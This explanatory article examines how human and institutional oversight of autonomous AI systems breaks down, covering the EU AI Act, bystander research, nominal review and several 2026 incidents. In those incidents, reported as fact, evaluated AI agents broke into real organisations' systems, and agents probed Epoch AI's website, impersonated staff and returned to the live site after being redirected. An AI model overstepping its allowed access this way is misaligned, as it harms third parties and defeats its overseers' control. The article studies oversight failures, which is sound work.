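# How institutional oversight of high-risk autonomous AI systems fails

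## What institutional oversight consists of and what counts as its failure

Institutional oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the people, rules and bodies used to approve, monitor, correct and, if necessary, stop an AI system. Some are inside the organisation that runs the system and others are outside it. Research on AI oversight borrows heavily from what engineers and psychologists learned from decades of automation in airlines, nuclear plants and factories. The subject has become pressing because companies and public bodies now give AI systems whole tasks, with no employee checking each step, in settings where a mistake can injure someone or cut off their income.

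### Autonomous systems and high-risk uses

An autonomous AI system, usually called an agent, chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. For example, an agent might pick a flight, pay for it and rebook the hotel, rather than only answer a question about flights. European Union (EU) law has no separate category for such systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes input from its environment and acts on that input in ways that may change the environment, and it applies the general rules for AI systems to agents.

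Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers call a system "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas moral philosophers since Kant have used the word for the capacity to govern oneself by principles one has endorsed. Only the engineers' sense applies to present AI systems. Medsker and Virmani argue that a company which blames an accident on its agent's "autonomous" nature draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's permissions and authorised its use.

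A use is high-risk when an error can seriously harm people, rights, property or infrastructure. Examples would be an agent that reroutes trains around a broken signal, or one that checks benefit claims and suspends payments it classifies as suspect. An AI laboratory may also let an agent write and run code on the computers that train its next model, where an error can damage the laboratory's own systems or, through an internet connection, someone else's.

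The AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, gives "high-risk" a narrower meaning. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires a third-party assessment, or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include safety components in transport infrastructure and certain systems that govern access to public services. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, makes the first assessment of whether it is high-risk, and both its manuals and its advertising count as evidence of the intended use. A company cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes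 them.

The train agent and the benefits agent could therefore qualify, but the laboratory's coding agent probably would not, since software research is not on the list. The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls in that group. Still, studying oversight only within the legal category would leave out much of what AI companies do with their own agents, so the wider meaning is more useful.

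### Who oversees, and when

Oversight works at four levels. The person who supervises the system is closest to it, such as the caseworker who sees the benefits agent's suspensions and can reverse them. The organisation running the system is the next level up, and it writes the rules, hires the staff and pays for their time. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its systems or examines its safety claims. The regulator is a public authority with legal powers.

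At the second level, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that can run at the same time, using examples from a hospital. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. A system designer monitors results across many patients for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy, and may retrain the model. A compliance officer checks overall compliance with regulations and contracts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the work inside a company differently. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

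Regulators' powers vary with the law that grants them. In the EU, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, can inspect premises, impose fines, and order companies in its remit to explain their AI systems and give access to them. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, which combines the third and fourth levels.

Each level can act at three times. Prior review comes before an organisation runs, releases or changes a system. For example, the benefits agency might test its agent on last year's claims. Oversight during operation means watching and correcting the agent while it works. After-the-fact review starts once the agent has acted, and perhaps caused harm, as when an auditor samples a month of suspensions. In a November 2026 example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

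Opinions differ on how much oversight can achieve in the middle period. The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, ranks this period as potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before a decision takes effect. That is more realistic for a benefits decision that waits in a queue than for an agent that completes hundreds of actions in a minute. Medsker and Virmani count speed of execution among the main reasons accountability breaks down, and Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact. Oversight of faster agents therefore depends more on what people decide before the agents start.

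### The oversight loop

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to keep a room at a set temperature. Overseers monitor the system, assess risks against a goal, decide what to do and intervene, and the results feed into the next round of monitoring. An institution must also choose the goal and appoint the overseers before the loop starts, and learn from each round so that the next one goes better. Institutional oversight therefore has six steps: set limits, assign authority, observe, judge, intervene and learn.

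Setting limits requires a written standard for what the system may do and when it must halt. The benefits agency might allow its agent to suspend a payment for five days but never to close a case, and might require it to halt after fifty suspensions in a day. Setting these limits is difficult for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways no one can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

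Assigning authority requires an owner, meaning a named person or body answerable for the decision. Gaube and colleagues insist that organisations must designate and train people for oversight, which does not arise by accident. Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, as summarised by Baker McKenzie (2026), likewise puts bounding the risks and making humans accountable ahead of technical controls.

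Overseers need information to observe the agent, and that information can be missing, late, or scattered over several computer systems. Even when it is on the screen, they may overlook or misread it. Some problems are visible only across many cases. A caseworker who sees one suspension at a time is unlikely to notice that the agent mostly suspends people with irregular wages, but an analyst with a month of data could find the pattern in an afternoon.

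Judging means comparing the system's action with the standard and deciding whether to accept the action. This takes time and skill, and organisations can limit both. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions and access to the primary evidence, so that the reviewer does not have to rely on the AI system's own summary.

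Intervention depends on stop authority, a named person or body's recognised power to halt a system, but authority alone is not enough. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's capability, which includes skill and willingness as well as authority, from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on its cost and on the harm that stopping might cause. Halting the benefits agent leaves new claims waiting, and halting the train agent during a rerouting could be dangerous. Often the right intervention is smaller than a full stop, such as correcting a decision or escalating, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it.

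The last step, learning, requires a record of what the system did, what the overseers saw, and why they decided as they did. The record should include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Without a record, the agency cannot tell whether fifty suspensions a day was a sensible limit and will have to guess at the next one. Incident reporting laws extend this step beyond a single organisation.

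### Failure mode, cause and effect

A failure mode is a specific way a part of a system or process can fail to do its job. It differs from the cause of the failure and from its effect, though accident investigators often confuse the three.

Suppose the benefits agency has a program that emails an alert when payment suspensions pass the daily limit. One Friday the program sends the alert, but nobody with the power to halt the agent reads it. The unread alert is the failure mode. The cause is that the alert went to the address of a manager who left in the spring, and no one had updated the list. The effect is that the agent keeps suspending payments until Monday, and several hundred households miss their rent.

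Distinguishing a failure from its cause and its effect changes what the agency should repair. Correcting the address removes one cause, but a spam filter or a public holiday could leave the same alert unread next month. Requiring the agent to halt automatically unless someone acknowledges the alert within an hour limits the effect, whatever the cause. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method for listing how each part can fail and what to fix first, depends on this distinction.

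### Failure of the system and failure of its oversight

An AI system can fail badly while its oversight works. This happens if the benefits agent wrongly suspends four hundred payments at nine in the morning, but an official halts it ten minutes later and staff restore the money by noon.

The reverse case is harder to see. Imagine that the agent makes no serious error for a month, during which a reviewer approves all six thousand of its decisions at four seconds each. Nobody is harmed, and the agency's files record a completed human review for every case, yet the reviewer could not have caught a serious error. Kasneci and Kasneci call such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and warn that a high rate of unchanged approvals may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review. More informative measures than the approval rate include the time a reviewer spends on each case and the share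 of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find.

Outcomes are also weak evidence because a single good or bad result reveals little about how well oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which has to be assessed over many cases. Overseers can also do damage themselves, by overriding a correct decision or introducing their own biases. Some errors leave no sign that even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time could detect, and the fault may then lie with whoever decided that human review was an adequate safeguard. It is therefore more accurate to say that oversight fails when a step of the loop does not do its job, whether or not harm follows, though people often discover the failure through harm or a near miss.

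### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The AI Act's provision on human oversight is Article 14. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider builds some of these measures into the system and leaves others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be in a position to:

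- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

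Of the steps in the loop, Article 14 mainly covers observing, judging and intervening, and mainly by the supervising person. It sets no minimum review time and no required error rate for reviewers. A company also cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer, because human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, according to Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines.

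None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

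Systems already on the market before the new dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agent that an agency installs in 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for about three years before Article 14 applies to it.

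### Where the failures strike

Six failure modes recur in the oversight of autonomous AI systems. The table places each at the step where it first breaks the oversight loop, though most also weaken other steps.

| Failure mode | Step where it strikes | What is missing | Other steps it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility: several overseers could act, and each leaves it to the others | Assign authority | An owner | Intervene |
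| Nominal review: a reviewer signs off without being able to catch an error | Judge | Time and skill | Observe |
| Late review: nobody examines the action until it has taken effect | Set limits | A standard that makes review a condition of acting | Observe, intervene |
| Warning without a stop: someone sees the danger, and the system keeps running | Intervene | Stop authority | Learn |
| Dependence on the overseen: the overseer relies on the developer for access, data or money | Observe | Information from an independent source | Judge, intervene |
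| Gap in remit: an incident falls outside every authority's responsibilities | Learn | A record that some authority must receive and act on | Assign authority |

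## Diffusion of responsibility among many overseers

An institution can have many people watching an AI system and still have nobody who acts. One reason is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. The best-known evidence for it is a laboratory experiment on how students respond to a medical emergency.

### The seizure experiment

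John Darley and Bibb Latané wanted to explain why witnesses to an emergency so often fail to help. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they recruited 72 students for what they called a discussion of the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to prevent embarrassment. The experimenter said participants would take turns talking for about two minutes and promised not to listen. Each session actually had only one participant, and the other voices were recorded.

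The first speaker was a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures, especially when studying hard. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, and after about two minutes fell silent. The student could not hear whether anyone else had gone for help. Some students believed they were alone with the victim, some that one other person was listening, and some that four others were.

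Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before it ended. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Those who did respond also took longer in the larger groups. The samples were small, so 31 per cent means four students out of thirteen, but the trend held after six minutes, when every lone listener had reported the emergency, against 62 per cent of those in the largest group.

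The students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, rather than decided against it, and that the supposed presence of others made it easier to stay undecided.

### What extra watchers add

The victim needs at least one bystander to help. Suppose that each of *n* bystanders acts independently with probability *p*. The probability that none of them acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that someone does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

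| Bystanders | Share who reported the seizure before it ended | Chance that someone acts | The same chance if each stayed at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 62% | 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 31% | 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84 | 0.9999 |

Adding four more listeners barely improved the victim's chance of getting help. If each of the five had been as likely to act as a lone listener, the victim would have gone without help less than once in ten thousand cases. Instead, each person became less likely to act, by about enough to cancel the gain from numbers. A group of five does worse than a single person if each member's chance of acting is below 1 − 0.15^(1/5), or about 32 per cent, where 0.15 is the chance that a lone listener does not act.

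Independence is a fair assumption for students in separate rooms, but less so for colleagues who can see one another. In a second 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the people who waited alone reported it. If people in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, someone would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of groups, but someone did so in only 38 per cent. People saw their neighbours sitting calmly and took this as a sign that the smoke was harmless. An engineer is in much the same position after noticing an odd message in a shared monitoring channel and seeing that eleven colleagues have read it without replying.

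### How far the effect holds

Later research found the bystander effect to be smaller and more conditional than textbooks once suggested. Peter Fischer and colleagues, in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), pooled 105 effect sizes from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. People helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the helper risked physical harm. Danger makes it clear that something is wrong, which removes one reason to wait.

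Security camera footage of real disputes looks even more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), examined recordings of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine in ten disputes, and this was more likely when more people were present.

The two findings are compatible because Fischer and colleagues measured how likely one person is to help, whereas Philpot and colleagues measured whether the victim got help from anyone. A victim can be more likely to get help from a group even if each member is less likely to help than someone alone would be. If each of five people independently has a 45 per cent chance of stepping in, about half the rate of Darley and Latané's lone students, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

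Emergencies in AI oversight are seldom obvious. An early warning might be a strange line in a log, or a benefits agent that has suspended more payments than usual. No one is visibly hurt, there are several innocent explanations, and the person who speaks up risks looking foolish. In laboratory experiments, the bystander effect is relatively strong under these conditions. However, the experiments mostly put strangers in one-off situations, while employees have job descriptions, training and a manager to answer to. The 1968 results are a reason to doubt that five reviewers are five times as safe as one, but they do not predict how often a particular review team will fail.

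### Many hands and redundant guards

Dividing work among people also spreads responsibility, regardless of their psychology. Suppose a procurement officer at a benefits agency bought the agent, a lawyer approved the contract, the IT department connected the agent to the payment system and a manager set the daily limit on suspensions. The agent then mistakenly suspends payments to several hundred households. Each of the four contributed to the harm, and each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the others.

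The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge each person involved by whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an official who ought to have known. On this approach, several people can each be fully responsible, because blame need not be divided among them. Thompson thought this better than blaming whoever is at the top, who often did not know about the decision, or blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets each person in it off.

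When many people oversee a system, diffusion of responsibility explains why nobody acted before a harm occurred. It is also hard to find anyone answerable afterward, which is known as the problem of many hands. The two can reinforce each other, since people who expect that nobody will trace a failure back to them have less reason to prevent it.

Companies adopting AI seem prone to both. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column in a Canadian legal magazine, reports how executives and lawyers answered when its author asked who was responsible for AI risk. One answer was "We have a committee." Members of such committees usually have full workloads already, and they only deliberate and recommend, so none of them is responsible for the consequences. Others answered that IT had approved the tool, but an IT department checks whether software is secure and compatible,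 and cannot fulfil a doctor's or lawyer's professional duties. Still others trusted their staff to use AI responsibly. That leaves each employee to decide how to check the output, and after an error nobody can tell whether the employee or the institution was at fault. The column is based on conversations and doesn't measure how common each answer is.

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding more of them. If a pump fails one time in ten, two independent pumps fail together one time in a hundred. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons and accidents, described how this approach can go wrong with guards at nuclear sites. Redundant safeguards can share a weakness that defeats all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Unlike pumps, people can also shirk, and a guard may check a door less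 carefully if a colleague will check it later. If two guards each slacken until they fail one time in three, the pair fails one time in nine, slightly more often than a single attentive guard who fails one time in ten. Finally, the apparent safety of redundancy can tempt an organisation to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

Unlike guards at a door, overseers of AI often each see only part of the problem. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, describes an example from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A researcher reading a transcript might see unexpected model behaviour, a security system could register suspicious use of passwords, and the people running the infrastructure might see a malfunctioning service. Hugging Face saw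 an intrusion. Each view suggested a different problem with its own routine response, and it was unclear inside OpenAI who could stop the evaluation. The bystander arithmetic does not directly apply here, because it assumes that each bystander sees the whole emergency. Singh concludes that adding reviewers does not help unless their findings feed into a judgement about the evaluation as a whole.

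### Irregular and its customers

In 2026, a single testing contractor and several of the largest AI developers made the kind of mistake Sagan described. The contractor, Irregular, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that developers know the danger before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In some of these tests, the simulated network was connected to the internet, and models attacked real companies' systems.

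Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs, which the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In all six, the model's instructions stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to a "misunderstanding" with its partner and says neither side knew of the open connection. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

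A later alignment assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic had therefore started looking six months after the earliest known intrusion. During those six months, the contractor, the customer and at least two of the victims could each, in principle, have discovered that something was wrong.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives reasons why this was hard. The company typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer within 48 to 72 hours. Fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident, usually after hundreds of steps. Because the models are supposed to attack things, the logs are full of suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong. This explains well why nobody spotted the intrusions, but it is a weaker explanation for the open connection, which was part of the set-up and which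 either party could have tested before the first run. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, as would live monitoring, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

The published accounts do not settle why neither party checked, though they suggest that the two had different ideas of what was normal. Irregular regards controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet, but Anthropic was telling its models that they had no internet access. OpenAI, another customer, likewise describes the tests as intended to be isolated (OpenAI, 2026). If nobody writes the arrangement down, a contractor that sometimes allows a connection and a customer that assumes there is none can work together for months without either saying anything false.

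The arrangement also illustrates Sagan's point about added risk. Anthropic ran these models without the filters and monitoring it attaches to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do unrestrained. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, but it relied on its contractor for that containment and had not verified it.

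The same fault affected other developers. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's running log of such cases, quotes press reports that Meta and Google models were also involved. According to those reports, Google had known since July and kept quiet until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, saying its model had done no harm. Four developers were paying the same company to test their models, and any one of them could have protected the rest by checking the connection.

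The companies involved divide the responsibility differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different ones. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, so the people who trained them also bore some responsibility.

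Most of the fixes aim to make assumptions explicit. The company Irregular plans to document each test's set-up, assumptions and parameters and agree on them with the customer. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope and stopping conditions with outside testers, and how incidents get reported. Anthropic has set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

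Anthropic also said in July that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to counter the bystander effect, provided the contractor does the same. With Darley and Latané's figures, the chance that neither of two parties responds to an emergency falls from about 14 per cent to about 2 per cent if each acts like a lone bystander instead of counting on the other.

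### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Responsibility can lapse even without many overseers, as a smaller case from October 2026 shows. Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and states that they reached no private data. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live site twice.

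Neely, drawing on the incident reports that both organisations published, writes that Trajectory's own account includes an oversight gap when a manager went on medical leave. Such a gap can occur without anyone being careless. A duty that belongs to one person stops when that person falls ill, unless someone else has taken it on, and colleagues who see the tests still running may well assume that someone has. Hospitals and air traffic control rooms address this by treating the handover as a separate task, which is complete only when the incoming person accepts the duty. An AI evaluation that runs for days needs the same procedure, because the agents will keep working through a weekend or a sick leave.

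Epoch AI had no part in the evaluation until the agents arrived at its website. It later proposed three minimum standards: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during a test, and full reporting after it. Informed consent would most directly affect this problem, because an organisation that has agreed to a test knows whom to call when something strange appears in its logs.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

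So far, responsibility has spread so widely that nobody held enough of it, but after a death it can fall on one person.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, but she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip.

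The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide guilt, published its findings in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's self-driving unit and the state had contributed to the crash. The unit had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who watch a machine that nearly always works. Its managers could check recordings from inside the cars to see whether operators were paying attention, but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager. Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently, and the state had no process for examining a company's safety plans before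 allowing its cars on the road. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired, as a contributing factor.

The state thus left safety to the company, the company left it to the operator, and the operator left it to the software. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The bystander experiments do not show that this was harmless or an improvement, because people with different jobs are less likely to leave a task to each other than people who share a job. The second crew member had their own tasks, such as logging events on a computer, and would have been well placed to notice a colleague watching a phone.

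Vasquez, who was at the lowest level of oversight, is the only person convicted over the death. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term, from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447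 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the automation had left them with poor information and little time.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic example, since she was looking at a phone when she should have been watching the road. But Elish's idea concerns the gap between a person's share of control and their share of the blame, which can exist even when the operator is at fault. In Tempe that gap was wide, partly because of what can be proved in a criminal case. The prosecution had video of Vasquez's face in the seconds before the impact. It is much harder to prove a crime from a series of reasonable-sounding management decisions, such as putting one person in each car and seldom checking whether she was watching the road.

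When an organisation's AI agent fails, the human closest to the failure will often be a reviewer who clicked "approve". If the only visible consequence is that this reviewer loses their job, the managers who set the pace of review learn nothing and have no reason to change it.

### The end of OpenAI's Preparedness team

A reorganisation can also spread responsibility, though outsiders often find it hard to tell whether it has. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks from the company's models, and moved its duties to other groups. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an automatically generated entry in the organisation's AI incident database, records concern that this dilutes safety oversight while OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public and loses senior staff. The entry classifies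 the change as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody has reported harm from it.

OpenAI has defended this kind of change before. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The case for integration is reasonable. Specialists who sit with the engineers can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may hear of it late and have little influence over the schedule. Other staff may also neglect safety if they come to see it as the separate team's job.

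Critics argue that a duty which was one group's main work may become a minor part of several groups' work. Each new group also has its own goals and deadlines. The Preparedness team's dissolution is weak evidence either way, because its effect depends on how the team's duties were handed over. If one person can still declare a model too dangerous to release, and is not also responsible for releasing it on time, little may have been lost. If four department heads must now agree on who should raise such a concern, the critics are right.

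### A named owner, and what the owner needs

The natural remedy is to give each decision one named owner. An experiment on a New York beach, reported in Thomas Moriarty's *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), supports this. A researcher settled near a sunbather and later walked away, leaving a radio behind, which a second researcher then stole. When the first researcher had asked the sunbather to keep an eye on things, 95 per cent of sunbathers intervened, compared with 20 per cent when the researcher had only made a passing remark.

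An institution can name in advance the person who decides whether a test may start, whether it may have internet access and whether it may resume after a fault. Assigning each decision to a specific person is more useful than appointing a general "owner of AI risk", because colleagues then know whom to call about it. Several people can still monitor the test, as long as they have distinct tasks and report to the person who decides. Where two companies share a test, they need to agree which of them owns each decision, and both need to sign the same description of the set-up. Each owner also needs a deputy, so that someone remains responsible when the owner is away.

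A serious objection to naming an owner is that it may only decide in advance who will be the scapegoat. Vasquez was a named individual with a clear duty and access to the brake. A company that wants to avoid blame could put a junior employee's name beside every risky decision and call this accountability.

Naming an owner works only if the owner also has power and information. The owner must be able to refuse or halt the work, even when that hurts the company, without needing a superior's permission or risking their career. Singh recommends that OpenAI have a safety team that can require changes beyond the immediate repair and withhold approval to restart, and that the reasons for each restart be recorded. The owner also needs to know what the other overseers have found, since an owner who sees only one team's logs will miss whatever that team misses. But there must be little enough information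 for one person to examine, or the owner becomes another overloaded reviewer.

In most organisations, different people hold the power and the information. A vice-president who can stop a project may never see a transcript, and the analyst who reads the transcripts cannot stop anything. If the organisation names either of them as the owner and changes nothing else, that person will oversee the project poorly and be easy to blame when it fails. The organisation also has to get the evidence to the vice-president or give the analyst the right to halt the work. At Uber, the decision that most needed an owner was whether one operator per car was enough. It should have belonged to a manager who had the recordings of inattentive operators and the authority to keep the cars off the road.

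## Human review that approves without examining

A named owner with the power to refuse can still approve decisions without examining them. Such review is nominal, because the organisation records it as done even though it could not have caught an error. Outsiders have trouble spotting it because the log entry looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined the decision. Some reviewers face more decisions than they can check. Others have enough time but trust the machine over the evidence, or have lost the skill needed to check its decisions.

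### Decisions that outrun their reviewers

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) models how overload affects approval at a software company where AI agents write code. Automated tests run on each change, and a person must then approve it before release. *G* is the number of decisions per hour that need approval, and *H* is the number per hour that a person can properly verify. To verify a change, the reviewer must be able to work out, in the time available, what it does, why, and how it could go wrong, not just see that the tests passed.

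Reviewers can do this while *G* is no greater than *H*, but as *G* rises above *H*, they have less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once *G* passes some multiple τ of *H*, reviewers stop verifying and approve based on proxies, such as passing automated tests. They call this "ritual review". The reviewer still has the authority to approve, but nobody has both that authority and the capacity to understand the decision. This is the "responsibility vacuum" of the paper's title, and it can arise even when every employee follows the procedure and all the software works as designed.

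Companies often respond to a bad release by adding more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this can make review worse, even though the tests catch the faults they are designed to find. Reviewers have another green tick to read for each test but no extra time, so they have less time for the code itself. Eventually they get out of the habit of opening the code, and *H* falls although the team is no smaller.

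The model is an argument without measurements. Its claim that reviewers with too little time cannot verify everything is close to arithmetic. Its claim that review collapses suddenly at a threshold is less certain. Some errors are obvious within seconds and others take an hour to find, so the quality of review might well decline gradually. The model also assumes that the agents' output can outgrow any staff, but a company can cap that output if it is willing to lose some speed.

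Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone responsible for a batch of decisions, or for the whole system, instead of for each decision separately. At a benefits agency, for example, one official might answer for all of Tuesday's payment suspensions and examine a sample of them properly, and nobody would claim to have read the rest.

### Five reviewers and a thousand decisions

Suppose the agency's agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and five reviewers must approve them all. The reviewers have an average of 18 seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes three minutes, each reviewer can complete 20 an hour, so the team can check 100 of the 1,000 decisions. If they choose those 100 at random, they will miss about nine in ten harmful decisions, even if they make no mistakes in the cases they check. Checking every decision would take 50 reviewers.

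The team could instead spend 18 seconds on each of the 1,000 cases. This works better than reviewing a random sample of 100 if a glance reveals more than a tenth of the harmful decisions, as it might when the errors are blatant. It will catch few errors that show up only when someone reads the file. Either way, the agency's records will look better with 1,000 completed reviews than with 100.

The reviewers can catch many more harmful decisions if they can pick out the risky cases. The share they catch is *s* × *c*, where *s* is the share of harmful decisions that get a proper check and *c* is the chance that a reviewer who checks a harmful decision corrects it. With random selection, *s* is 10 per cent. The table shows how many of ten harmful decisions the team would catch on average if it always checked 100 cases.

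| How the team picks its 100 cases | Harmful decisions among them | Caught if reviewers correct all of these | Caught if they correct 80% | Caught if they correct 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| By a risk score that finds half the harmful decisions | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| By a risk score that finds 80% of them | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

A good risk score depends on a sign of trouble that is visible before the decision takes effect, and that sign should come from somewhere other than the agent's own reasoning. If the agent confidently mistakes irregular wages for fraud, and the score relies on its stated confidence, the case will never reach a reviewer. A score built from past errors can also miss new kinds of error.

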